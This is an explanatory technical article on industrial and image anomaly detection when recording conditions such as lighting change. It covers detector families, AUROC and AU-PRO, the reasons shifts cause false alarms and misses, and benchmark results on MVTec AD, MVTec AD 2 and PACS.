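# Anomaly detection under distribution shift

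## What does an anomaly detector learn, and what is a shift in normal data?

Anomaly detection is the part of machine learning concerned with finding observations that depart from an established pattern, such as a cracked casting, a fraudulent payment, or a tumour in a tissue slide. Normal examples are usually plentiful and abnormal ones scarce, so the typical detector learns from normal examples alone and scores each new input by how far it departs from them. This works as long as the recording conditions stay the same. Suppose a factory photographs metal brackets under a warm lamp, trains a detector on a few hundred pictures of sound ones, and later replaces the lamp with a cold white one. The next sound bracket looks bluer, and its highlights fall in different places. Its picture now differs from every training picture, and nothing in the training data shows that the difference is harmless.

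Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift. MVTec AD 2, a public collection of inspection images, has real examples because it shows each object under several lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), a replication of a recent detector, compares results under each condition with results under regular lighting. One version of the detector lost about five percentage points of detection accuracy under one change of lighting and almost nothing under another. The individual figures are noisy because they come from a single training run and very few normal images per condition.

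### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly using probability. Let $p^+$ be the density of normal data. An anomaly is any input $x$ with $p^+(x) \le \tau$, for some small threshold $\tau$. This definition is useful only if normal data lie mostly within a fairly small region of all possible inputs. The review calls this the concentration assumption, and anomalies need not satisfy it.

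Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs of brackets, so a detector uses a substitute, a function $f$ that gives each input an anomaly score. A higher score means that the input is less like the normal training data. Training on only normal examples is called one-class training. Ruff and colleagues give two reasons for it: labelled anomalies often do not exist, and where a few do, they rarely cover all the ways things can go wrong.

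An operator picks a threshold and rejects every item that scores above it. A sound bracket above the threshold is a false alarm, and a defective bracket below it is a miss. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal item, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

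In an invented example, four sound brackets under the warm lamp score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, and two defective ones score 0.30 and 0.60. This gives eight pairs of one defective and one sound bracket. The defective bracket at 0.60 outscores all four sound ones and the one at 0.30 outscores three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. A threshold of 0.25 would catch both defects but also raise one false alarm.

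### Four ways to score an input

*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts image detectors into four families, which differ in what they keep from the normal data and what they measure against it.

One family of detectors draws a boundary around the normal class. Its best-known deep member is Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), introduced by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A neural network $\phi$ with weights $W$ maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points of all normal images towards a fixed centre $c$ by minimising their average squared distance $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$, plus a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its own squared distance from $c$. A network that outputs $c$ for every input would reach zero distance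 but detect nothing. To prevent this, Deep SVDD fixes $c$ before training, at the average of the untrained network's outputs, and leaves out the bias terms that would let the network produce a constant. Training then pushes the network to extract whatever the normal images have in common, including the lighting if the same lamp lit all of them.

Reconstruction methods compress an image $x$ and try to rebuild it as $\hat{x}$. They typically use an autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle layer, and score the image by its reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Trained only on normal images, the network should rebuild normal parts well and defects badly. The width of the middle layer is hard to choose, because a network with no compression copies its input, including any defects, while one that compresses to a single number can do little better than return an average image. Even sensible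 settings can fail, because deep networks sometimes generalise well enough to rebuild defects that were absent from their training data.

Memory-bank methods skip training on the factory's images altogether. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, built PatchCore, the reference method of this kind. It passes each normal image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and takes features from the middle layers, where they are still local and less tied to ImageNet's own categories. Each position in the image yields one feature vector, averaged with its neighbours. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical sizes: 784 vectors per image and some 200,000 for a product with 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore thins this pile out by repeatedly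 keeping the vector that lies farthest from those it has already kept, so that rare but normal appearances survive. A test image then gets the score

$$s(x)=\max_{p}\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \|p-m\|,$$

where $p$ runs over the patch vectors of the test image and $m$ over the bank $\mathcal{M}$. In words: find each patch's nearest normal neighbour, and report the patch whose neighbour is farthest away. The original method also raises the score when that neighbour is itself isolated in the bank. One strange patch is enough to condemn an image, which suits scratches and is less comfortable when a new lamp has made many patches slightly strange.

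The remaining family uses two networks. A frozen, pretrained teacher turns the image into features, and a student learns to reproduce those features on normal images. Because the student isn't trained on anomalies, its output should differ from the teacher's on them, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. In early versions, the two networks had similar architectures and both received the raw image. Deng and Li (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, argue that this is a weakness because such a similar student can end up matching the teacher's output on anomalies too.

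### Reverse distillation

Deng and Li's remedy, usually called RD4AD, runs the student network in the reverse direction from the teacher and limits the information it receives. Several methods for shifted data build on this design.

1. A normal image enters the teacher $E$, a WideResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights never change. Three of its blocks each yield a feature map, a grid with one vector per position. The shallow maps are fine-grained and carry colour, edges and texture, while the deep ones are coarse and carry structure.
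2. A fusion block shrinks the shallow maps to a common size and merges all three.
3. An embedding block compresses the result into a small code.
4. The student $D$, a decoder with the teacher's layout in reverse, receives only this code and rebuilds the teacher's maps, beginning with the deepest.
5. Training adjusts the fusion block, the embedding block and the student together to shrink the difference between the rebuilt maps and the originals.

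The difference is a cosine distance. At position $(h,w)$ of layer $k$, with teacher vector $f_E^k$ and student vector $f_D^k$, it is

$$M^k(h,w)=1-\frac{f_E^k(h,w)^{\top}f_D^k(h,w)}{\|f_E^k(h,w)\|\;\|f_D^k(h,w)\|}.$$

This is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Length plays no part, so a student vector of (6, 8) would match a teacher vector of (3, 4) perfectly. The training loss averages the distance over the $H_k \times W_k$ positions of each layer and adds up the $K$ layers:

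$$\mathcal{L}_{KD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H_kW_k}\sum_{h=1}^{H_k}\sum_{w=1}^{W_k}M^k(h,w).$$

At test time, RD4AD builds the anomaly map from the same distances. It enlarges each $M^k$ to the size of the image, adds the maps and smooths the sum. The image's score is the maximum of the smoothed map, because an average would hide a small defect. When the anomaly is a whole object of the wrong class, Deng and Li sum the map instead.

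The method detects anomalies mainly because the embedding between teacher and student is narrow. The teacher was trained on about a million ordinary photographs, and its features change where there is a scratch. The embedding has learned to keep only the information needed to rebuild normal features, so it tends to lose the scratch. The student then produces features close to those of a clean surface, which differ from the teacher's at the scratch. Shortcut connections from teacher to student, which are common in image reconstruction, would undermine this by letting information about the scratch bypass the embedding.

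RD4AD reached an average AUROC of 98.5% on MVTec AD, the older and most widely used inspection benchmark, which has 15 product categories. Deng and Li also tested the contribution of its parts. AUROC was 96.0% with a bottleneck taken from the pretrained network without further training, 97.9% with the trained embedding block, and 98.5% once the fusion block was added. Scoring with the shallowest map alone gave 90.1%, while either of the deeper maps alone gave more than 97%, and combining all three worked best. All these results come from test images recorded in the same way as the training images.

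*Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) introduces GNL (generalised normality learning), and *Filter or Compensate* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces FiCo. Both methods keep this architecture and add terms to its loss. They address a problem with the bottleneck, which discards whatever was absent from the normal training images, including how an object looks under a new lamp.

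### A new lamp or a new defect

Deng and Li explicitly assume that normal images follow the same distribution in training and testing, and they count anything outside that distribution as an anomaly. Taken literally, this definition makes a sound bracket under the cold lamp an anomaly, so a detector that rejects it is working as specified. The failure therefore comes partly from the specification, and a better network trained to the same specification may not fix it.

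The specification does not distinguish between two ways an input can differ. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each input as a pair $X=(X_a,X_e)$. The content, $X_a$, determines whether the item is anomalous. The style, $X_e$, depends on the environment, meaning one set of recording conditions such as a hospital, a camera or a lighting setup. A crack changes the content. Lighting, background and camera angle are nuisance factors, which change the style without affecting whether the item is faulty. A robust detector should respond to changes in content but not to changes in style. The paper turns this requirement into a causal definition of invariance.

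Their banking example shows that the confusion can cause both false alarms and missed fraud. If nearly all the legitimate payments in the training data fall within business hours, a detector may come to rely on the time of day. It then flags legitimate payments made at midnight and misses fraud that takes place at noon. One-class training encourages this kind of shortcut because every recurring feature of the recording conditions coincides perfectly with being normal, and the training data contains no counterexamples.

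The line between style and content also depends on the task. A yellowish tint on a white plastic part may come from the lamp or from overheated plastic, and the pixels could look much the same either way. Ruff and colleagues describe a related class of contextual anomalies, such as a freezing day in the Amazon, which would be normal in Antarctica. In that setting the detector receives the context as an input, whereas the bracket detector receives only the image, with no information about the lighting.

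Some recent methods try to use a physical regularity to separate shift from defects. They work with the residual, the difference between a test item's features and those expected of a normal item. *NFAD* (2026) treats the residual under shift as a nuisance part and an intrinsic part, and observes that a change in recording conditions moves features coherently across the whole image, whereas defects are sparse and local. This assumption seems reasonable for scratches on brackets. It is weaker for semantic anomalies, Ruff and colleagues' term for a wrong kind of object, such as a dog among cats, because the anomaly may fill the frame. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) also splits features into components, but warns that nothing guarantees they correspond to "shift" and "defect".

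The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mislead because it appears in the names of two opposite goals. The goal of OOD detection is to reject inputs unlike the training data, and Roth and colleagues describe ordinary industrial inspection this way. OOD generalisation means making a model work on such inputs. Anomaly detection under shift needs some of each, because the detector must accept a sound bracket under the cold lamp and still reject a cracked one. Cao, Zhu and Pang classify the problem as OOD generalisation, since the detector should judge shifted data correctly rather than refuse to judge it.

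### The problem stated formally

Cao and colleagues write $\mathcal{X}_s$ for the source distribution, which supplies the in-distribution (ID) data, and $\mathcal{X}_t$ for the shifted one. Each item has a label $y$, 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. Training uses only normal items from the source:

$$\mathcal{D}_s=\{x\in\mathcal{X}_s \mid y=0\}.$$

The test set $\mathcal{D}_t$ draws on $\mathcal{X}_s\cup\mathcal{X}_t$ and contains both labels. The task is to learn a score $f$ such that

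$$f(x_i)<f(x_j)\quad\text{for all } x_i,x_j\in\mathcal{D}_t \text{ with } y_i=0,\ y_j=1.$$

Every anomaly must score higher than every normal item, even when the two come from different conditions. For example, a faintly scratched bracket under the old lamp must score higher than an undamaged one under the new lamp. This is equivalent to requiring an AUROC of 100% on the pooled test data from both conditions.

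The published figures mostly measure something easier. Cao and colleagues' tables give a separate AUROC for ID data and for each shifted condition, and each AUROC compares items only with others from the same condition. The bracket example shows how much this comparison can miss. Suppose the cold lamp adds exactly 0.30 to every score. The sound brackets now score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65, and the defective ones 0.60 and 0.90.

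| Test set | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Warm lamp only | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Cold lamp only | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Both lamps pooled | 25 of 32 | 78.1% |
| Sound brackets under the cold lamp, defective ones under the warm lamp | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

The old threshold of 0.25 now rejects every sound bracket, even though the detector seems unaffected when measured under one lamp at a time. The last row corresponds to one of two protocols in *ShiftSplit-AD*. This protocol alters only the normal test images, to isolate the shift's tendency to cause false alarms. The other alters both normal and anomalous images, as in the row for the cold lamp alone. Readers comparing AUROCs across papers need to know which kind of test set each paper used.

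Real shifts are less uniform than a constant rise in scores. Liao and colleagues report that, with a memory bank, a shift raises scores overall but by different amounts from patch to patch, which also worsens the ranking of items within a single condition. AUROC per condition therefore captures some of the damage, though it misses the part caused by a constant rise.

### What a method may know about the shift

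Methods for this problem differ in what they take for granted, and three settings cover most of them.

The strictest setting allows no knowledge of the shift. Cao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues work in this setting, training only on normal ID images. Both GNL and FiCo alter these images to add variety, and Liao and colleagues object that this reintroduces knowledge of the shift, because an alteration helps most when it resembles the shift to come. They attribute GNL's good results on changed contrast to its use of contrast adjustment in training. The objection has merit, although a factory engineer who knows that lamps age could fairly anticipate a change in lighting.

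In another setting, the training images are still all normal, but they come from several sources, or environments, and each image is labelled with its source. Carvalho and colleagues use tissue slides from five hospitals, which differ in staining, imaging protocol and patients, and train on slides from two or three of them. The labels make it possible to identify directly which features of healthy tissue images vary between hospitals. This setting requires normal data collected under more than one set of conditions, and the hospital where the detector is used may still differ from all of those in training.

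In the third setting, the detector gets unlabelled data from the new conditions before it has to detect anomalies there. Liao and colleagues set aside 20% of the shifted test images for adaptation and evaluate on the other 80%. Such images are often easy to get because the production line generates them anyway, but they may include defects, and a method that pulls all the new data towards the old normal data will pull in the defects too. *SPARC* (2026) uses a variant of this setting, with a handful of calibration images from the deployment site. It estimates the nuisance from the differences among those images, so it cannot separate variation due to the new conditions from ordinary variation between good parts, and it removes both.

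## Why do standard detectors fail when conditions change, and how badly?

Standard detectors have normal images from one set of conditions and a score for how far an image departs from them, which is enough to explain most of their failures when conditions change. They have neither source labels nor calibration images from the new conditions.

### Why a harmless change raises the score

Take a detector that scores an item by its squared distance from a centre $c$, as Deep SVDD does. Write $z$ for the features of a normal item under the training lamp, and let a new lamp add the same displacement $\delta$ to the features of every item. The new score is

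$$\|z+\delta-c\|^2=\|z-c\|^2+2\,\delta^{\top}(z-c)+\|\delta\|^2.$$

If $c$ is the average of the normal features, the middle term averages to zero over normal items, and the average score rises by $\|\delta\|^2$, which depends only on the length of the displacement. On average, a cold lamp therefore raises a bracket's score as much as a crack that moves its features equally far.

A real change of lamp doesn't shift every item's features equally, and other detectors measure distance differently, but they have the same problem. In a memory-bank detector, the test patches' features shift while the stored features stay fixed. In RD4AD, the teacher extracts features of the new lighting, but the student still reconstructs features typical of the old lighting.

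One-class training makes the problem worse because it rewards any feature that stays constant across normal images, whether it describes the bracket or the lamp. Cao and colleagues make the same point about backgrounds, which a model can wrongly learn as part of what is normal.

Standardising a factory's training photographs more tightly can make this worse, because a detector that measures changes in standard deviations reacts more strongly when a feature that barely varied in training shifts. Suppose hue has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the training images, because one lamp lit them all, while a measure of surface texture has a standard deviation of 1, because castings differ. A lighting change that shifts the hue by 0.5 then counts as five standard deviations, and a crack that changes the texture by 3 counts as only three, so the detector rates the lighting change as more anomalous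 than the crack.

### Why some anomalies disappear

A shift can also make detectors miss anomalies. Cao and colleagues note that some anomalies in shifted data resemble the background or style of the training images, and so receive low anomaly scores.

For example, suppose a detector scores each patch by how far its brightness is from normal, and a scorch mark darkens the surface by 3 units. Under the training lamp, undamaged patches score 0 and the mark scores 3. A brighter lamp adds 2 units everywhere, so undamaged patches now score 2, while the mark, at −3 + 2 = −1, scores 1. The mark is now the most normal-looking spot on the anomaly map. If an image's score is the maximum over its patches, undamaged and scorched images both score 2, and AUROC drops from 100% to 50%.

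With more features the same thing happens in part. Let the anomaly displace the features by $e$ and the shift by $\delta$. For an item that would otherwise sit at the centre, the score is

$$\|e+\delta\|^2=\|e\|^2+\|\delta\|^2+2\,e^{\top}\delta.$$

When the two displacements are at right angles, the last term is zero and the anomaly scores $\|e\|^2$ higher than a normal item under the same lamp. When they partly oppose, the last term is negative and the gap narrows or reverses. Assuming right angles is not safe for real features, since *NFAD* finds that nuisance and defect directions overlap heavily.

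### One threshold under two kinds of light

When a new lamp raises every score equally, as in the bracket example, moving the threshold may not help, even if the detector separates normal items from anomalies perfectly under each lamp. For example, four normal items might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalies 6 and 7. If brighter light adds 4 to every score, the normal items score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the anomalies 10 and 11.

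| Test set | AUROC | False alarms at a threshold of 4.5 | Misses at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Bright light | 100% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Both pooled | 87.5% | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The pooled figure is lower because the bright normal items at 6, 7 and 8 match or outscore anomalies from the original light. Raising the threshold to 8.5 would stop the false alarms but miss both anomalies from the original light, and no threshold classifies all twelve items correctly. An engineer who knew the light had changed could subtract 4, but the detector cannot learn this correction from its training data.

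Cao and colleagues define the task over pooled data but report one column per condition, and nothing in the paper indicates that the column for noise, say, also includes clean images. The README for their released code lists one inference script per dataset, which is consistent with each column covering only its own condition but doesn't prove it. If each column does stand alone, the published losses below understate what an operator with a fixed threshold would experience.

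### What normal images leave open

Better training on the same images cannot fully solve this. Suppose two factories make red-painted panels and have identical training photographs. Each then photographs a panel that looks orange, in one factory because the lamp has aged and in the other because a batch of paint is faulty. If these two photographs are also identical, any detector trained in the same way will give them the same score. Whatever the threshold, it will either raise a false alarm in the first factory or miss the defect in the second. A larger network would not help, and neither would more photographs taken under the original lamp, since both factories could add the same ones.

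Telling an ageing lamp from bad paint requires information beyond the panel's appearance, such as photographs of normal panels under a second lamp, a few examples of bad paint, or an assumption about how lamps affect the image. The conveyor belt often provides a clue, because an ageing lamp tints the belt as well as the panel, but it isn't visible when the panel fills the frame.

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, reach a related limit from another direction. They ask whether richer features will eventually make a universal anomaly detector possible, and argue that they will not. Their toy model describes each item by $d$ attributes. For normal items, all of these are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. An anomaly differs only in one attribute, whose mean moves by $\Delta$. The detector flags items that are improbable under the normal distribution, which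 here means items with a large $\|x\|^2$. With the threshold at $d+y\sqrt{2d}$, the share of anomalies it catches (TPR, the true positive rate) exceeds the share of normal items it flags (FPR, the false positive rate) by a shrinking amount:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\approx\mathrm{FPR}+\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}\qquad\text{for large } d.$$

Every irrelevant attribute adds its own random variation to $\|x\|^2$, which hides the contribution of the one that matters. For anomalies three standard deviations out and a threshold that flags 5% of normal items, the detector catches about 85% of anomalies with one attribute, roughly one in six with 100, and fewer than 6% with 10,000, which is barely better than flagging at random.

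Reiss and colleagues don't discuss lamps in this model, but it also applies to changes in lighting. The score depends only on the distance from the origin, so if lighting is one of the attributes and a new lamp moves it by $\Delta$, sound items under that lamp have exactly the same distribution of scores as anomalies under the old one. AUROC between the two groups is 50%, whatever the value of $d$. The model is much simpler than real image features, which are correlated and have different scales, but nothing about real features would by itself make lighting affect the score less than damage does.

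Their experiments show the dilution on real data. On Pima, a small medical dataset with eight attributes per patient, they trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy people and tested whether it could pick out those with diabetes. Adding attributes in order of relevance improved the result up to the fourth attribute, and each one after that made it worse. They then tested image detectors on Cars3D, a set of 17,568 rendered cars that vary in model, rotation and elevation. The detectors did poorly when the anomaly was an unusual viewing angle. A linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies did better on the same features, which shows that the features contained the viewing angle but the other information in them obscured it in the distance score.

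In the Cars3D task, the viewing angle was the anomaly, but for someone inspecting engine blades through a borehole, it is a nuisance. A representation that ignores angle suits the inspector and is useless for Cars3D, and photographs taken from one angle do not show which task applies. A follow-up, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), proposes the general principle that a good detector uses the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. The principle is sound but hard to apply, since the anomalous attribute is usually unknown in advance. Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that a detector needs some prior idea of what the anomalies will look like, even though the purpose of anomaly detection is to find things that nobody expected.

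### How large the losses are under artificial shifts

Cao and colleagues built the first broad benchmark for the problem in 2023, from four existing image collections.

| Collection | Normal training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 3,629 images of sound items in 15 categories | The test images with altered brightness, altered contrast, defocus blur or Gaussian noise, at severity 3 of 5 |
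| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of one class out of ten | The same four corruptions at severity 5 |
| MNIST | Grey handwritten examples of one digit | MNIST-M, which combines the digits with random coloured patches |
| PACS | Photographs of one class out of seven, such as elephants | Paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes |

For the last three, one class is normal and the rest are anomalous, and the results are averaged over each choice of normal class. In a harder variant of the MNIST test, all even digits are normal and all odd ones anomalous. The kinds of shift differ a good deal. Adding noise to an MVTec AD image still leaves the same cable with the same cut in it, while going from a photograph of an elephant to a sketch changes almost everything except the shape.

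They ran four detectors three times each and averaged the results. Two of them, Deep SVDD and RD4AD, appeared above. KDAD is an earlier detector built on a teacher and a student, and f-AnoGAN rebuilds images with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce images that pass for real ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three collections, each under its original condition and one shifted condition.

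| Detector | MVTec AD | With noise | MNIST | MNIST-M | PACS photos | PACS sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 70.0 | 59.1 | 97.7 | 49.9 | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| f-AnoGAN | 75.7 | 39.1 | 97.5 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| KDAD | 85.5 | 82.0 | 98.9 | 54.9 | 88.2 | 51.4 |
| RD4AD | 98.6 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 58.1 | 81.5 | 55.1 |

All four detectors score near-perfectly on the original digits but at or near chance on MNIST-M. In the even-and-odd variant, RD4AD falls from 88.7% to 51.7%. On CIFAR-10, where the corruptions are at full strength, it falls from 84.6% to 65.3% under changed contrast and 58.8% under noise. The losses look much smaller on MVTec AD, and RD4AD loses even less under the other three corruptions there, scoring 96.5% under changed brightness, 94.1% under changed contrast and 98.9% under blur, which is no loss. A plausible reason for the difference between noise and blur is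 that noise adds fine local texture to every patch, much as scratches do, while blur removes it.

Some of these results are less reliable than others. Deep SVDD scores below chance on PACS photographs before any shift, so its results there have little to do with changed conditions. The detailed MNIST results for Deep SVDD and f-AnoGAN also seem to contain a copying error. The entries for digits 3 and 8 agree to two decimal places, as do those for 4 and 9, and the entries for 0 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 7 nearly match. The rows for KDAD and RD4AD don't repeat this way, and they support the same conclusion.

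The averages on MVTec AD also hide wide differences between products. Under noise, RD4AD still scores 100% on leather but drops from 97.8% to 55.4% on zippers. KDAD reaches 95.5% on the same noisy zippers, so the defects are still detectable, and the problem is how RD4AD measures departure from normal.

Severity matters just as much. Cao and colleagues varied the contrast corruption on MVTec AD from level 1 to level 5 and found that RD4AD and two versions of it with added generalisation methods lost about 30 to 35 points at the highest levels. The table above uses level 3, where RD4AD loses fewer than five points. The benchmark's mildest-looking results therefore depend partly on the severity level its designers chose.

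Results on PACS give the clearest sign that a shift can reverse a ranking as well as raise every score. With elephants as the normal class, KDAD scores 91.8% on photographs and 15.5% on sketches. At 15.5%, a random sketch of another object outscores a random sketch of an elephant less than one time in six. This is 34 points below chance, which is very unlikely to be an accident. Adding a constant to every score would not change the ranking, so the change in style must have raised the elephants' scores more than the anomalies' scores. RD4AD shows a weaker reversal in several cases, such as 46.2% on paintings with giraffes as the normal class, but a result only four or five points below chance may be an accident.

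Chen and colleagues tested more recent detectors on the MVTec AD part of this benchmark in 2024. Like PatchCore, SimpleNet and PNI score features from a pretrained network, and PNI also uses each feature's position in the image and its surroundings. RD++ extends RD4AD with simulated anomalies and a loss that makes normal features more compact. All values are AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | Original | Brightness | Contrast | Blur | Noise |
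|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 99.6 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 90.2 | 66.1 |
| SimpleNet | 99.4 | 90.6 | 71.7 | 91.6 | 76.1 |
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| RD++ | 98.7 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 84.4 |
| RD4AD | 98.6 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 90.1 |

The table ranks the detectors by their results on the original images, where the best and worst differ by one point. When the contrast changes, the gap grows to almost 28 points, and the two detectors that did best on the original images come last. As the hue example above suggests, detectors may gain the last tenths of a point on a nearly saturated benchmark by fitting the recording conditions more closely, though five detectors are too few to establish a rule. Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a competing detector, ran all the detectors in the table themselves except RD4AD, so the comparison depends on how well they set up each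 one.

PatchCore holds up well in this table, but not under a stronger shift. On PACS, it falls from 77.5% on photographs to 52.1% on sketches, and SimpleNet falls from 91.6% to 47.5%. PatchCore handles moderate corruptions of industrial images better, but neither detector is robust to changed conditions in general.

Corruptions alter the object along with its surroundings, so they don't show how much a detector depends on the background alone. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) tests this more directly, using a version of MVTec AD that keeps the objects, the defects, and the training and test split but replaces the plain backgrounds with random textures from public-domain photographs. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. Much of the problem was false signals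 in the corners of the images, where there is usually no object.

### How large the losses are under real changes in lighting

A new lamp changes an image differently from added noise, because it moves highlights and shadows and can reveal or hide a dent. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection that includes such lighting changes, in response to the saturation of older benchmarks. Its eight categories are cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Each appears under at least four lighting conditions, among them regular, underexposed and overexposed images and images with additional light sources. Several categories are hard for other reasons, such as transparent liquid, mirror-like metal, or specks that cover less than a thousandth of the picture. Two of the test sets are hidden, one with regular and one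 with mixed lighting, and MVTec, the company behind the dataset, scores submissions on its own server.

The usual measure here is AU-PRO, which rates how well a detector marks defective regions. For each possible threshold, it averages the share of each defective region that the detector marks and plots this average against the false-positive rate, which is the share of defect-free pixels marked by mistake. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a stated false-positive rate, scaled so that 100% is perfect. The older convention sets this limit at 30%, but Heckler-Kram and colleagues prefer 5%, arguing that no factory would accept a system that marks nearly a third of the defect-free surface.

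*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* reports that the detectors it tested stay below 60% average AU-PRO. In *SuperAD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report second-hand that AU-PRO for MSFlow, a detector that estimates the density of normal features, is 51.1% lower on the hidden test set with mixed lighting than on the one with regular lighting. This is almost certainly a relative fall of about half, because hardly any detector scores high enough on this dataset to lose 51 percentage points.

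Zhang and colleagues also list F1 scores for seven detectors, taken from the dataset paper. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector marked. It requires a specific threshold, so unlike AUROC computed within one condition, it reflects the errors that result when a new lamp raises all scores. The values are percentages averaged over the eight categories.

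| Detector | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| RD++ | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13% |
| DSR | 10.9 | 9.5 | 13% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| RD4AD | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |

Three detectors lose about half of their score, and the others lose very little. SimpleNet is among the fragile ones, as it was under artificial contrast and noise. On rice, MSFlow drops from 19.1% to 1.8%, and EfficientAD, a fast teacher-student detector, drops from 15.0% to 0.5%. RD4AD is again fairly steady, losing only two points on sheet metal, from 41.3% to 39.2%.

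PatchCore's small drop in F1 is weak evidence of robustness because its F1 was already very low under regular lighting. Its AU-PRO is much better, which suggests that it ranks pixels reasonably well but that its threshold was badly placed even then. *Reproducing INP-Former* quotes the AU-PRO values from the dataset paper, at the strict limit of 5%. With images of 512 × 512 pixels, PatchCore falls from 41.9% under regular lighting to 35.8% under mixed lighting, and EfficientAD falls from 40.0% to 25.3%. At half that resolution, PatchCore falls from 28.8% to 26.0% and EfficientAD from 30.8% to 19.2%. Higher resolution improves both detectors' scores but doesn't make either less sensitive to lighting.

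These values conflict with the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for the same measure and strict limit, which are 58.7% for EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore. The higher figures may have been calculated with the looser 30% limit, which often gives scores about twice as high on this dataset. AU-PRO scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same limit.

*Reproducing INP-Former* also gives the only results broken down by individual lighting condition. INP-Former extracts a few prototypes of normal appearance from each test image and uses them to rebuild the image's features. The standard version, which uses six prototypes, reaches an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on the public part of MVTec AD 2. Most of this 36-point drop comes from harder objects and smaller defects rather than lighting, since the same model scores only 68.2% under regular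 lighting alone.

The table shows the change in percentage points from regular lighting. Normal and anomalous images always come from the same condition. "Shift 1" to "shift 3" are other lighting setups, which differ between categories. AU-PRO uses the 5% limit.

| Condition | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
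| Underexposed | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

Darkness hurts both versions, and overexposure hardly affects them. Little else is certain, because there was only one training run and each category has 15 anomalous and only 4 to 12 normal images per condition. With 12 normal images and a true AUROC near 68%, the standard error for one category is about 10 points. The cans category illustrates this noise, with the six-prototype version scoring 56.1% under regular lighting, 69.4% under shift 1 and 45.6% under shift 2. Averaging over eight categories reduces the noise, and using the same scenes in each condition reduces it further, but a difference of two or three points could still be due to chance.

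The same results provide a rough check on the threshold problem. Averaged over the 47 combinations of category and lighting, AUROC within a single condition is about 67% with either one prototype or six. Ranking images from all lighting conditions in a category together gives averages of 65.8% with one prototype and 63.4% with six. Some loss from pooling is expected if score levels differ between lamps. The loss is far smaller than in the invented example, perhaps because INP-Former takes its prototypes from the test image itself, so they share its lighting.

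### Changes of viewpoint, background and pose

The camera's viewpoint can change as well as the lighting. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced AeBAD, a dataset of aero-engine blade images taken from a real engine or a full-size replica. Inspectors photograph such blades through boreholes in the engine, and the view and lighting depend on where the borehole is. Since nobody knows in advance which engine will need inspection, the training images cannot cover the view inspectors will have.

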